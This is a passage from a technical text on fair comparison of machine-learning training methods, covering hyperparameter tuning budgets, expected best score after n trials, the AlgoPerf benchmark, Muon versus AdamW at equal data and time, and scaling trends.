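Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their settings. In 46 of them, all the results came from a fixed learning rate, and only one paper had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. The team then compared LoRA with nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates for each method. These are some of their accuracies on mathematics problems for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, averaged over three runs with a rank of 128 and a batch size of 64:

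| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% |
| 0.000063 | 13.23% | 18.11% |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | **20.68%** |
| 0.00063 | **20.46%** | 19.11% |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 9.57% |

A paper that fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 could have reported that PiSSA improves on LoRA's accuracy by half, from 9.12% to 13.67%. At 0.002, LoRA would have won by almost 4 points. Both comparisons give the two methods the same settings, but the gaps mostly reflect how far each method is from its own best learning rate. When each method uses its best learning rate, their scores differ by only 0.22 points.

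On Qwen3-0.6B, another small model, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of each other. In larger tests, which mostly covered LoRA and four of the variants, the best and worst methods typically differed by at most 1 to 2 points. The order of the methods also changed with the rank. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at low ranks and 0.33 points ahead at rank 256.

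He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants, on images as well as text. The learning rate mattered more than any other hyperparameter, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. There may be real exceptions, such as LoRA-One, which Lee and colleagues mention. Its inventors swept the learning rate and still reported an improvement of about 2%. The small gaps after tuning make it doubtful that the much larger published gains came from the methods themselves, although small gaps don't prove that the methods are equivalent.

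### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

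With a learning rate of $\eta = 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, the weight reaches the minimum at $w=0$ in one step. Between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, it overshoots but still gets closer with each step, and above $2/\lambda$ every step takes it further away. If the curvature is 10, the best learning rate is 0.1 and training diverges above 0.2. If the curvature is 100, these values fall to 0.01 and 0.02.

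The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction in which the weights move. The direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. This highest curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

The team estimated this eigenvalue at the start of fine-tuning for several variants that differ from LoRA only in their starting values. On Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature for PiSSA was about 10 times as high as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's. The curvature is probably higher partly because the correction is the product $BA$, so a small change in $A$ has a larger effect on the output when $B$ starts with large entries instead of zeros.

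The relationship between curvature and the best learning rate is only approximate. For two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times as high, but the best learning rate was still about one-eighteenth as high. The team measured curvature only at the start of training, and it can change later. Starting values can't explain differences between LoRA and variants such as DoRA, which may begin from the same point and diverge later.

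### A difference that survived tuning

Tuning doesn't always remove the differences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A hyperparameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives, trying at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates for each method.

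On a simple task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 93%, and ASFT scored 87%. The score was the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a reference. With an 8-billion-parameter model and more varied instructions, the methods split into two groups. The four pairwise methods, including DPO, train only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and they won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on the ArenaHard test. The four pointwise methods, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, won 13.5% to 17.3%.

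There are 70 ways to pick four methods out of eight, so if the grouping made no difference, the pairwise methods would take the top four places with probability 1/70, or 0.014. They also took the top four places with a different model, Mistral 7B. Since every method was tuned with the same search, poor tuning is a much less likely explanation for this gap than for the gaps in the LoRA papers.

Repeating such a comparison on another model will probably require tuning again. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) searched a dense grid of settings on several model sizes and concluded that DPO needs separate tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation objective.

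Two of the alternatives in the comparison, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, and tuning it raised ASFT's score on another test, AlpacaEval 2, by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5. Adding a parameter arguably goes beyond tuning and makes these new methods. But setting $\beta=1$ recovers the original version, so a search that includes this value can't end with a worse validation score than the original, and only the size of the gain is informative.

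### When one optimiser can imitate another

Choi and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to optimisers. The inclusion argument is that if some choice of hyperparameters makes optimiser A behave like optimiser B, then a fully tuned A cannot do worse than B, at least on the measure used for tuning.

The simplest case is Momentum, which keeps a running sum $u$ of past gradients $g$:

$$u \leftarrow \gamma u + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta u.$$

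With $\gamma = 0$, it becomes plain gradient descent. Adam can imitate Momentum in a less obvious way. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, its update is

$$m \leftarrow \gamma m + (1-\gamma)g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is Adam's learning rate and $v$ is the running average of squared gradients. If both optimisers use the same $\gamma$ and start from zero, then $m = (1-\gamma)u$. Now make $\epsilon$ so large that $\sqrt{v}$ hardly matters. The denominator is then almost the same for every weight, and the update becomes

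$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\alpha(1-\gamma)}{\epsilon}\,u.$$

Choosing $\alpha = \eta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ turns this into Momentum with learning rate $\eta$.

Suppose $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 for one weight and 0.01 for another. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, Adam divides the two updates by numbers that differ a thousandfold. With an $\epsilon$ of 10,000, it divides them by 10,010 and 10,000.01, which differ by only 0.1%. Adam would then need a learning rate of 10,000 to imitate Momentum with $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Someone who thinks of $\epsilon$ as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero would be unlikely to try these values. Yet Choi and colleagues got their best ImageNet accuracy, 77.1%, from NAdam, a close relative of Adam, with an $\epsilon$ of 9,475.

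In all their experiments, Choi and colleagues found that no general optimiser did worse, within the error bars, than one it could imitate. Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict this. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues found that Adam generalised worse than plain gradient descent, and *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of benchmark tests for optimisers, included cases where Adam lost to simpler methods. Both studies left $\epsilon$ and Adam's other constants at their default values. Choi and colleagues reproduced some of these results and then widened the search. On one of Wilson's image tasks, the four optimisers then reached almost the same test error. On two *DeepOBS* tasks, Adam moved ahead of Momentum, and Momentum ahead of plain gradient descent.

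By this argument, researchers probably haven't tuned a method enough if it loses to a special case of itself. But the general method is only guaranteed to do at least as well if the search is unlimited, and its extra hyperparameters make the search harder. Choi and colleagues used tens to hundreds of trials per task, so someone who can run only five may still do better with the simpler optimiser. The argument also doesn't help when neither optimiser can reproduce the other's updates, as with AdamW and Muon.

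### How much tuning is equal?

*DeepOBS* recommends giving every method the same computational budget for tuning, particularly when some methods have more hyperparameters than others. This stops researchers from spending 500 trials on their own method and five on the baseline. The recommendation doesn't specify which hyperparameter values those trials should cover.

Suppose that for both of two methods, the good learning rates cover half an order of magnitude, such as 0.001 to 0.003. For the baseline, years of experience have narrowed the search to two orders of magnitude. For the new method, researchers search over four. If they draw learning rates at random on a logarithmic scale, each trial has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a good one for the baseline and a 1 in 8 chance for the new method. After eight trials each, the chances of having found at least one are

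$$1-(3/4)^8 \approx 90\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(7/8)^8 \approx 66\%.$$

Searching the same range for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a range centred on good values for one may miss good values for the other. Choi and colleagues therefore chose a separate range for each optimiser. They searched a wide range first, narrowed it, and checked that the best values in the final search were not at the edge of the range. They admit that experience influenced their first guesses and that they can't quantify the effort behind it.

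The search procedure can also favour one method. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that random search may not compare optimisers fairly and does not resemble how people tune. It proposes using Hyperband, which starts many short runs and continues only the promising ones, and it includes tuning in the total training time. This is closer to what a user experiences, but stopping runs early can penalise a method that starts slowly and finishes well.

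Comparing only the best scores also ignores how easy each method is to tune. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still scored about 27% on both mathematics and code at a learning rate of 0.0011, while each of the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one of the two tasks. A user who can run only a few trials might therefore prefer PiSSA, even if its best score is no higher.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) points out that a comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be conclusive if the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning it more would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, its advantage could come from the method, the budget or both. Readers often can't tell which method had the larger budget. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that only 10% reported the number of tuning trials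 and 8% reported the ranges searched.

### The expected best score after n trials

Dodge and colleagues suggest reporting how the best score depends on the tuning budget. Suppose each trial uses hyperparameters drawn at random, independently of the others. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one trial scores $v$ or less. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ trials are at most $v$, which has probability $F(v)^n$. Let $F^-(v)$ be the probability that one trial scores strictly less than $v$. The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is then $F(v)^n - F^-(v)^n$, and the expected best score is

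$$E_n = \sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F^-(v)^n\big].$$

Researchers can estimate $F$ from the trials they have already run, so the curve needs no extra training.

In an invented example, method A scores 70% accuracy in five of ten trials and 72% in the other five. Method B scores 66% in eight of ten trials and 76% in the other two, so it is usually worse but has a higher best score. The chance that three trials of B all score 66% is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so their expected best score is $0.512 \times 66 + 0.488 \times 76 = 70.88$. In general, the expected best score of $n$ trials is $72 - 2\times 0.5^n$ for A and $76 - 10\times 0.8^n$ for B.

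| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **71.00** | 68.00 |
| 2 | **71.50** | 69.60 |
| 3 | **71.75** | 70.88 |
| 4 | 71.88 | **71.90** |
| 5 | 71.94 | **72.72** |
| 10 | 72.00 | **74.93** |

A is the better choice for someone who can run up to three trials, the methods are practically tied at four, and B is better with more than four. A paper that reported only the best of ten trials would show B winning by 76 to 72.

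This estimator of the curve tends to give values that are too low because it allows the same observed trial to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticises the estimator, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares it with an unbiased one. Averaging over all sets of four different trials in the example gives 71.95 for A and 72.67 for B, so B is clearly ahead at four trials. Neither estimator applies directly to a search like coordinate descent, where each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

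Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real models. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network was better for larger budgets. After all 50 trials, the best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

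Counting trials understates how much more time the neural network needed. One training run took 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression, so a researcher could have run 250 trials of logistic regression in the time it took to run 10 of the network.

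## Comparing methods at equal cost

An equal-cost comparison gives both methods the same budget, or measures how much each needs to reach the same score. People who train models want the best model they can get by a deadline with a limited number of processors. A method that learns more from each token doesn't help them if it is so slow that the baseline would have produced a better model by then.

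This argument is strongest for large language models. Developers usually stop training them when the budget runs out, while the loss is still falling, so it matters little which method would perform better at convergence. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending a fixed amount of compute on a very large model and stopping well before convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected the advice on model size, but they too asked how best to spend a fixed budget.

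### Units of cost

Steps are easy to count, but a step can involve any amount of computation. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps in an epoch without saving computation. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) rejected steps as the unit for an open contest because contestants could redefine what a step is.

Tokens, or examples for other kinds of data, are a good unit when data is scarce. Token counts don't depend on the hardware or the quality of the code, but they leave out how long each token takes to process.

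Counting arithmetic operations partly corrects for this, but programs with the same number of operations can run at very different speeds. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) timed two equivalent versions of a speech-recognition network. One took half as long as the other because its software library had special code for one type of layer. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing 30 of a language model's 32 layers cut the operations to an eighth and made training 11.2 times as fast. Setting half of the individual weights to zero didn't make training any faster on the processors they used.

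Elapsed time includes all of these effects, but every method has to run on the same machine, and the result also depends on how well someone programmed each method.

Some methods need a different unit because they don't use gradients. They score many slightly altered copies of the weights and move towards the better ones, so researchers can count how many copies each method evaluates. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) introduced PolyStep, one such method. On one image task, about 10 million evaluations allowed 3,180 updates with PolyStep and 100 times as many with OpenAI-ES, an older method, so matching updates would have given PolyStep 100 times as many evaluations. With evaluations matched, PolyStep reached 93.0% accuracy on a network of spiking neurons, against 79.6% for the best rival, but OpenAI-ES outperformed PolyStep on a network with a different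 non-differentiable component.

Buyers often care most about money, but prices change and differ between customers. Saving time can also cost money. For example, halving the training time by using four times as many processors doubles the bill.

### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf is a public benchmark for training methods, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Dahl and colleagues designed it to measure how many seconds a method takes to reach a target score. The first version had eight workloads, each consisting of a dataset, a network, a loss and a target. The workloads included image classification, speech recognition, translation and ad-click prediction. Every method ran on the same type of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

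Contestants could change the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the selection of training examples and the batch size. They could not change the network or write faster low-level code that would help any method. If a run missed the target within the time limit, its time counted as infinite.

To set the targets, the organisers tuned four standard optimisers with 200 trials each on every workload, using three quarters of the time limit. They retrained the best configuration with 20 seeds and took the median validation score as the target, so that the target would not depend on one lucky run.

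The benchmark has two tuning regimes. Under external tuning, each contestant supplies a range of hyperparameters, and the organisers try several settings from it on each workload. Only the fastest trial counts, as if the user had run all of them in parallel on separate machines. The original rules allowed 20 trials, and the competition cut this to five. The organisers repeat the whole search with five seeds and take the median time. Under self-tuning, each method gets one run per seed, and any time it spends searching for hyperparameters counts towards its training time. The first competition gave these methods three times the usual time limit.

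The organisers also prepared variants of most workloads, for example with a different activation function, and chose which ones to use only after entries had closed. A method that failed on a variant lost its credit for the original workload.

Let $r_w$ be a method's time on workload $w$ divided by the fastest entrant's time. AlgoPerf defines its score as an area under a curve, but for $n$ workloads this simplifies to

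$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{4-r_w}{3}\right).$$

The fastest method on a workload gets 1 point, one that takes twice as long gets 0.67, and one that takes four times as long or misses the target gets nothing. Because the score depends on relative times, a method's score can fall when a faster competitor enters.

### The competition results

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and scoring them took about 49,000 hours on the eight-processor machine. An entry based on Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, cutting training time by about 28% on average compared with the baseline, NAdamW, a variant of AdamW. Like Muon, Shampoo treats a weight matrix as a whole, and its win showed that such methods can save time as well as steps.

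Distributed Shampoo won mainly because it was reliable. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. No entry reached the target on every workload. The average speedup hides such failures because it counts a missed target as reached exactly at the time limit. CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average speedup, although it had a valid time on only four workloads.

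Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. It averages the model's weights over training, so it doesn't need a planned learning-rate decay. On the seven workloads that both could train, it was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, and it used one machine where that baseline used five in parallel. If all five machines stop as soon as one of them reaches the target, Schedule-Free AdamW used only $0.9/5 = 18\%$ of that baseline's machine time.

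*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 13 self-tuning entries on newer processors and nine workloads, including a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, with a score of 0.568. The second-placed entry, with 0.519, was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings introduced this average gradually over 500,000 steps, and its runs were far too short for the average to have much effect, so it was essentially well-tuned AdamW.

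The team also tried 100 configurations of each of several optimisers on every workload. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time taken to reach the target, extrapolating for some unfinished runs, so higher scores mean faster training. With the best configuration for each workload, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With a single configuration for all nine workloads, NAdamW averaged 0.99 and Muon 0.93. Muon was therefore the better choice for users who could tune for each task, while NAdamW was slightly better for users who needed one configuration for everything.

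### Public speed records

Speed contests apply the same idea with fewer restrictions. In modded-nanogpt, a public contest that Keller Jordan and others started in 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Contestants publish their code, so each can start from the current record.

A record proves that a complete recipe reaches the target in a certain time on certain hardware, which is enough for someone who wants to copy the recipe. It is weaker evidence about any one ingredient. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that contestants may change the network and the optimiser together, and that the runs are too short to show whether a speedup lasts. One way to isolate the optimiser is to put AdamW back into the record recipe and tune it again, although a recipe built around one optimiser may still favour that optimiser.

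### Muon and AdamW at equal data, time and tuning

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues compared the two optimisers in October 2026 on a single A100 graphics processor. They trained language models with 17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters for 5,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each. They also trained an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of two versions of CIFAR-100. One version had the same number of images in every class, and the other was long-tailed, with 450 images in the largest class and four in the smallest.

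For each of the four tasks, the team tried 23 configurations per optimiser, using one seed and a fifth of the full training length. They began with 12, added six to extend the range of settings, and finished with five that had more extreme settings. They then trained each optimiser's best configuration in full with five new seeds. For each seed, both optimisers started from the same weights and received the data in the same order, which gave 20 pairs of runs across the tasks. The team fixed the configurations and the analysis before opening the test sets, and scored each finished model on its test set once.

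To choose between candidates, they used the area under the loss curve, which is the validation loss averaged over the whole of training:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{H}\int_0^H L(x)\,dx.$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss after $x$ tokens, examples or seconds, and $H$ is the length of the comparison. Suppose two runs start at a loss of 5 and drop suddenly to 3, one after a tenth of training and the other halfway through. Their areas are $0.1\times5+0.9\times3=3.2$ and $0.5\times5+0.5\times3=4.0$, although the final models are equally good. The measure gives a better score to runs that improve early, which is useful to someone who may have to stop training at any moment. Dahl and colleagues object that improvements affecting only the start of training are irrelevant in most applications.

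The table shows how much lower the loss was with Muon than with AdamW, so a negative number means AdamW did better. Throughput is the number of tokens or images processed per second.

| Task | Area, equal data | Area, equal time | Final test loss, equal data | Muon's throughput ÷ AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 3.3% | −7.0% | 4.8% | 0.377 |
| Larger language model | 4.5% | −3.4% | 7.0% | 0.468 |
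| Balanced images | 17.0% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 0.339 |
| Long-tailed images | 22.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 0.414 |

At equal data, Muon had the smaller area on every task and the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. At equal time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead on both language models. Muon took up 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW.

The result at equal data is convincing for these models. On the smaller language model, Muon's test loss was 0.27 lower, while the loss varied by only about 0.005 between seeds. It is less clear whether the result extends to training with more tokens per parameter. The language models saw only about 1.2 and 0.6 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20, and Wen and colleagues had found Muon strongest at low ratios.

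The image results are harder to interpret because of overfitting. With AdamW, the final test loss on the long-tailed images was 5.77, which is worse than the 4.61 from giving each of the 100 classes the same probability. A time limit stops the slower optimiser at an earlier epoch, before it can overfit as much. This probably explains why Muon's lead in loss on these images was 41% at the end of the equal-time comparison but 26% in the final test.

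Akhtar and colleagues also estimated how well each optimiser would do with fewer tuning trials. They drew candidates at random from the 23 and measured the regret, which is how far the best candidate drawn falls short of the best of all 23.

| Candidates tried | Expected regret, AdamW | Expected regret, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With one candidate, Muon's regret is about 6 points higher than AdamW's on average. If the same gap holds for the language models, it would cancel Muon's 3% to 4% advantage there, even at equal data. With five candidates, the gap falls to 1.3 points, and Muon should stay ahead. These figures depend on the 23 candidates the team chose. Including more poor settings for AdamW would have raised its regret.

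### The break-even point

Whether an optimiser that is slower per token still saves time depends on two numbers. Let $\rho$ be Muon's throughput divided by AdamW's. By the time AdamW has processed $D$ tokens, Muon has processed $\rho D$, so Muon is ahead at that moment if

$$L_{\text{Muon}}(\rho D) < L_{\text{AdamW}}(D).$$

The condition is easier to use in terms of the token-equivalent speedup $s$, which is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number Muon needs. If Muon needs $D$ tokens, AdamW needs $sD$. When AdamW processes $q$ tokens per second, the two times are $D/(\rho q)$ for Muon and $sD/q$ for AdamW. Muon reaches the loss first if

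$$s > \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

For the smaller language model, $\rho = 0.377$ and $1/\rho = 2.65$, so Muon must reach the same loss with less than 38% of AdamW's tokens to take less time. Wen and colleagues found no speedup above 1.4 for any optimiser. With $s=1.4$, Muon would take $2.65/1.4 = 1.9$ times as long as AdamW on this setup. To break even, it would need 71% of AdamW's throughput.

The throughput ratio can change a great deal with the batch size, because the optimiser runs once per step however many tokens the step contains. The measured throughputs imply that an AdamW step on the smaller model took about 35 milliseconds, including 3 for the optimiser, and a Muon step took about 93, including 59 for the optimiser. If each step had 16 times as many tokens and the rest of the work grew in proportion, the steps would take about 517 and 610 milliseconds. The throughput ratio would then be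 about 0.85, and a speedup of 1.18 would be enough for Muon to match AdamW. AdamW's win on these small language models is therefore weak evidence about large training runs, and Akhtar and colleagues explicitly warn against extending it to them.

The learning-rate schedule also put Muon at a disadvantage in the equal-time comparison. On the smaller model, AdamW finished its 5,000 steps after about 176 seconds, when Muon had completed about 1,885 steps of a schedule planned for 5,000. A Muon run planned to finish in 176 seconds would probably have reached a lower loss. This could matter for the larger language model, where AdamW's final lead in loss was only 0.73%, with a 95% interval that included zero.

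### Counting the training a model inherits

The cost of a method also depends on when the counting starts. Xu and colleagues compared two ways to make a small language model. One is to train it from random weights. The other is to prune a larger model, which means removing its less important parts, and then train what is left. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its parameters in several ways, and trained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. They then trained models of the same final shape from random weights on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. These are some of the average accuracies on eight tests:

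| Pruning method and what it removes | Random start, 50 billion | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth (whole layers) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width (parts of layers) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP (parts of layers) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Wanda (individual weights) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Pruning beats training from random weights by 3.7 to 8.8 points if the comparison counts only the last 50 billion tokens. If it counts all 250 billion, training from random weights beats both versions of Minitron but still loses to FLAP and Wanda.

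Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training can make up for the lack of a parent model when pruning removes large parts, but not when it removes individual weights. The accuracies fit this conclusion only roughly, because FLAP removes large parts and still beat longer training. The team used a single data order and didn't measure variance between runs, so accuracy differences of about a point could be due to chance.

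Even the comparison at 250 billion tokens does not equalise compute, because the first 200 billion tokens of the pruning route went through a model almost twice as large. With the approximation of $6ND$ operations, where the pruned model has 4.5 billion parameters, the two routes cost

$$6\times(8.0\times200 + 4.5\times50)\times10^{18} \approx 1.1\times10^{22} \quad\text{and}\quad 6\times4.5\times250\times10^{18} \approx 0.7\times10^{22}.$$

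With the same number of operations, the model with random initial weights could have trained on about 400 billion tokens, which might have been enough to overtake FLAP. The calculation doesn't apply to Wanda, because its zeroed weights saved no time on these processors.

Which total to use depends on who trains the parent. Someone who downloads a free model only has to do the pruning and the training on the last 50 billion tokens. A company that trains its own parent should count all of the training, but it can divide the parent's share among several small models. If it prunes four models from one parent, it should count 50 billion tokens of the parent's training for each model, plus the 50 billion tokens that model is trained on after pruning.

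### Slow code and slow methods

People often object that measuring time penalises new methods for immature code. Engineers have spent years making AdamW fast, while the first version of a new optimiser may be a simple program written by its inventor. Akhtar and colleagues used the reference version of Muon and found that it could be made faster. In a test with one seed, using three rounds of matrix multiplication per step instead of five cut the larger language model's training time by 22% and raised the area under the loss curve by only 0.74%.

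Kasimbeg and colleagues reply that experiments can only measure particular implementations, not the abstract idea behind them. Someone choosing an optimiser today has to use the code that is available, even if a faster version is promised. Kasimbeg and colleagues also worked to reduce unfair differences in speed. AlgoPerf accepts methods written in two software libraries, JAX and PyTorch, and the gap in speed between them could be as large as 60% before the organisers improved the shared code, but was mostly within 12% afterwards.

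A poor result can also be due more to hyperparameters than to slow code. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, the JAX version of Muon scored 0.285 and the PyTorch version 0.423. Every processor repeats the same matrix calculations in the JAX version, while the PyTorch version divides them between processors. When Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time, dividing the calculations raised the score by 0.017 with the JAX hyperparameters and by 0.040 with the PyTorch ones. Switching to the PyTorch hyperparameters raised it by 0.109.

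Results stay useful for longer if researchers report the loss at each token count separately from the throughput. If someone later writes faster code for the same optimiser, readers can put the new throughput into the break-even condition without retraining the models.

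## Comparing trends across model and data size

The break-even condition uses a single number for the token-equivalent speedup, but a method's speedup can change with model size and training length. Researchers usually test new methods on small models because large runs are expensive, while the people who would save the most money train large ones. If the advantage shrinks with size, a small test makes the method look more useful than it is. If the advantage grows, people may drop a good method, and if it turns into a disadvantage, they will pick the wrong method. A trend comparison, which tests both methods at several sizes, can reveal these changes.

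Researchers have known since at least 2022 that the best architecture can change with scale. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* by training ten kinds of network at a range of sizes.

### Muon's lead at four model sizes

The table shows how much lower Muon's final validation loss was than AdamW's in the optimiser study by Wen and colleagues, for training lengths from 1× to 8× Chinchilla.

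| Parameters | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Muon finished ahead of AdamW in all 16 settings, but at every training length its lead on the largest model was less than a third of its lead on the smallest. For the largest model at the 8× training length, Muon had the lower loss but averaged 66.98% on ten tests of language and reasoning, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

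Gaps in loss are hard to compare across the table because loss curves flatten. With AdamW, the largest model's loss fell by 0.069 when the training length doubled from 1× to 2×, but only by 0.035 from 4× to 8×. Closing the same gap in loss therefore takes a larger percentage increase in tokens late in training.

### Converting a loss into tokens

Wen and colleagues convert each loss into a token-equivalent speedup, separately for each model size:

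1. Train the tuned baseline at several training lengths and record the final loss of each run.
2. Fit the curve $L(D) = F + A\,D^{-\alpha}$ to these losses, where $D$ is the number of tokens. $F$ is the floor, meaning the loss that a model of this size would approach with unlimited data.
3. Train the new method on $D_{\text{new}}$ tokens and record its final loss, $L_{\text{new}}$.
4. Invert the curve to find how many tokens the baseline would need for the same loss:

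$$D_{\text{base}} = \left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}}-F}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

5. Divide $D_{\text{base}}$ by $D_{\text{new}}$ to get the speedup.

The published losses for the 1.2-billion model are enough to work through an example. AdamW reached 2.905, 2.836, 2.787 and 2.752 at 1×, 2×, 4× and 8×. If $D$ counts multiples of the Chinchilla length, the curve $L = 2.665 + 0.24\,D^{-0.49}$ passes within 0.001 of all four. Muon's loss at 8× was 2.748, which is 0.083 above the floor, so

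$$D_{\text{base}} = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.083}\right)^{1/0.49} \approx 8.7 \quad\text{and}\quad s = \frac{8.7}{8} \approx 1.09.$$

AdamW would need about 9% more tokens to match Muon, which gives Muon a speedup of about 1.09. Across all the optimisers they tested, Wen and colleagues found speedups of up to 1.4 on the smallest model, roughly 1.3 on the next two sizes and about 1.1 on the largest. They counted tokens instead of time because earlier work had cut the extra computation of optimisers like Muon to less than 10% per step. But if Muon's steps take 10% longer, a speedup of 1.09 is slightly less than the 1.1 it needs to break even.

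The speedup's second decimal place is doubtful. If Muon's loss had been 0.003 higher, the speedup would have been 1.02, and 0.003 is the smallest improvement the team counted as real in its hyperparameter search. The downward trend is more certain, because at 1× the lead fell from 0.065 to 0.019, a much bigger change than 0.003.

### An error in the floor

The floor of a fitted loss curve is always an extrapolation, because no run reaches it. On the 130-million-parameter model, a curve fitted to AdamW's four losses from 1× to 8× has a floor of 3.11, which gives Muon a speedup of 1.38 at 8×. The same curve predicts an AdamW loss of about 3.219 at 16×, but Wen and colleagues measured 3.207 when they trained the model at that length. Refitting the curve to all five losses lowers the floor to 3.07 and Muon's speedup to 1.26.

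Changing the floor by about 1.5% removed almost a third of Muon's gain. The first fit had errors below 0.001, but a curve with three adjustable constants will pass close to four smoothly falling points even if its formula is slightly wrong.

### Hyperball

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the decline may come from the way researchers use weight decay with Muon. It introduced Hyperball, which can be added to Muon, AdamW or another optimiser.

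Most language models normalise the signals between layers, so doubling every weight in a matrix has little effect on the output. The output depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries. The matrix's overall size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A step of length 1 turns a matrix with norm 10 by about 0.1 radians, but one with norm 100 by only about 0.01. With ordinary weight decay, the norm drifts towards a level that depends on the learning rate and the weight decay, so these two settings only indirectly control how fast the matrix turns.

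Hyperball controls it directly. Let $R$ be the norm of the initial matrix and $u$ the update that the underlying optimiser proposes. Hyperball shrinks or stretches $u$ to length $\eta R$, subtracts it from the weights, and rescales the result to norm $R$:

$$W \leftarrow R\,\frac{W'}{\lVert W'\rVert}, \qquad W' = W - \eta R\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

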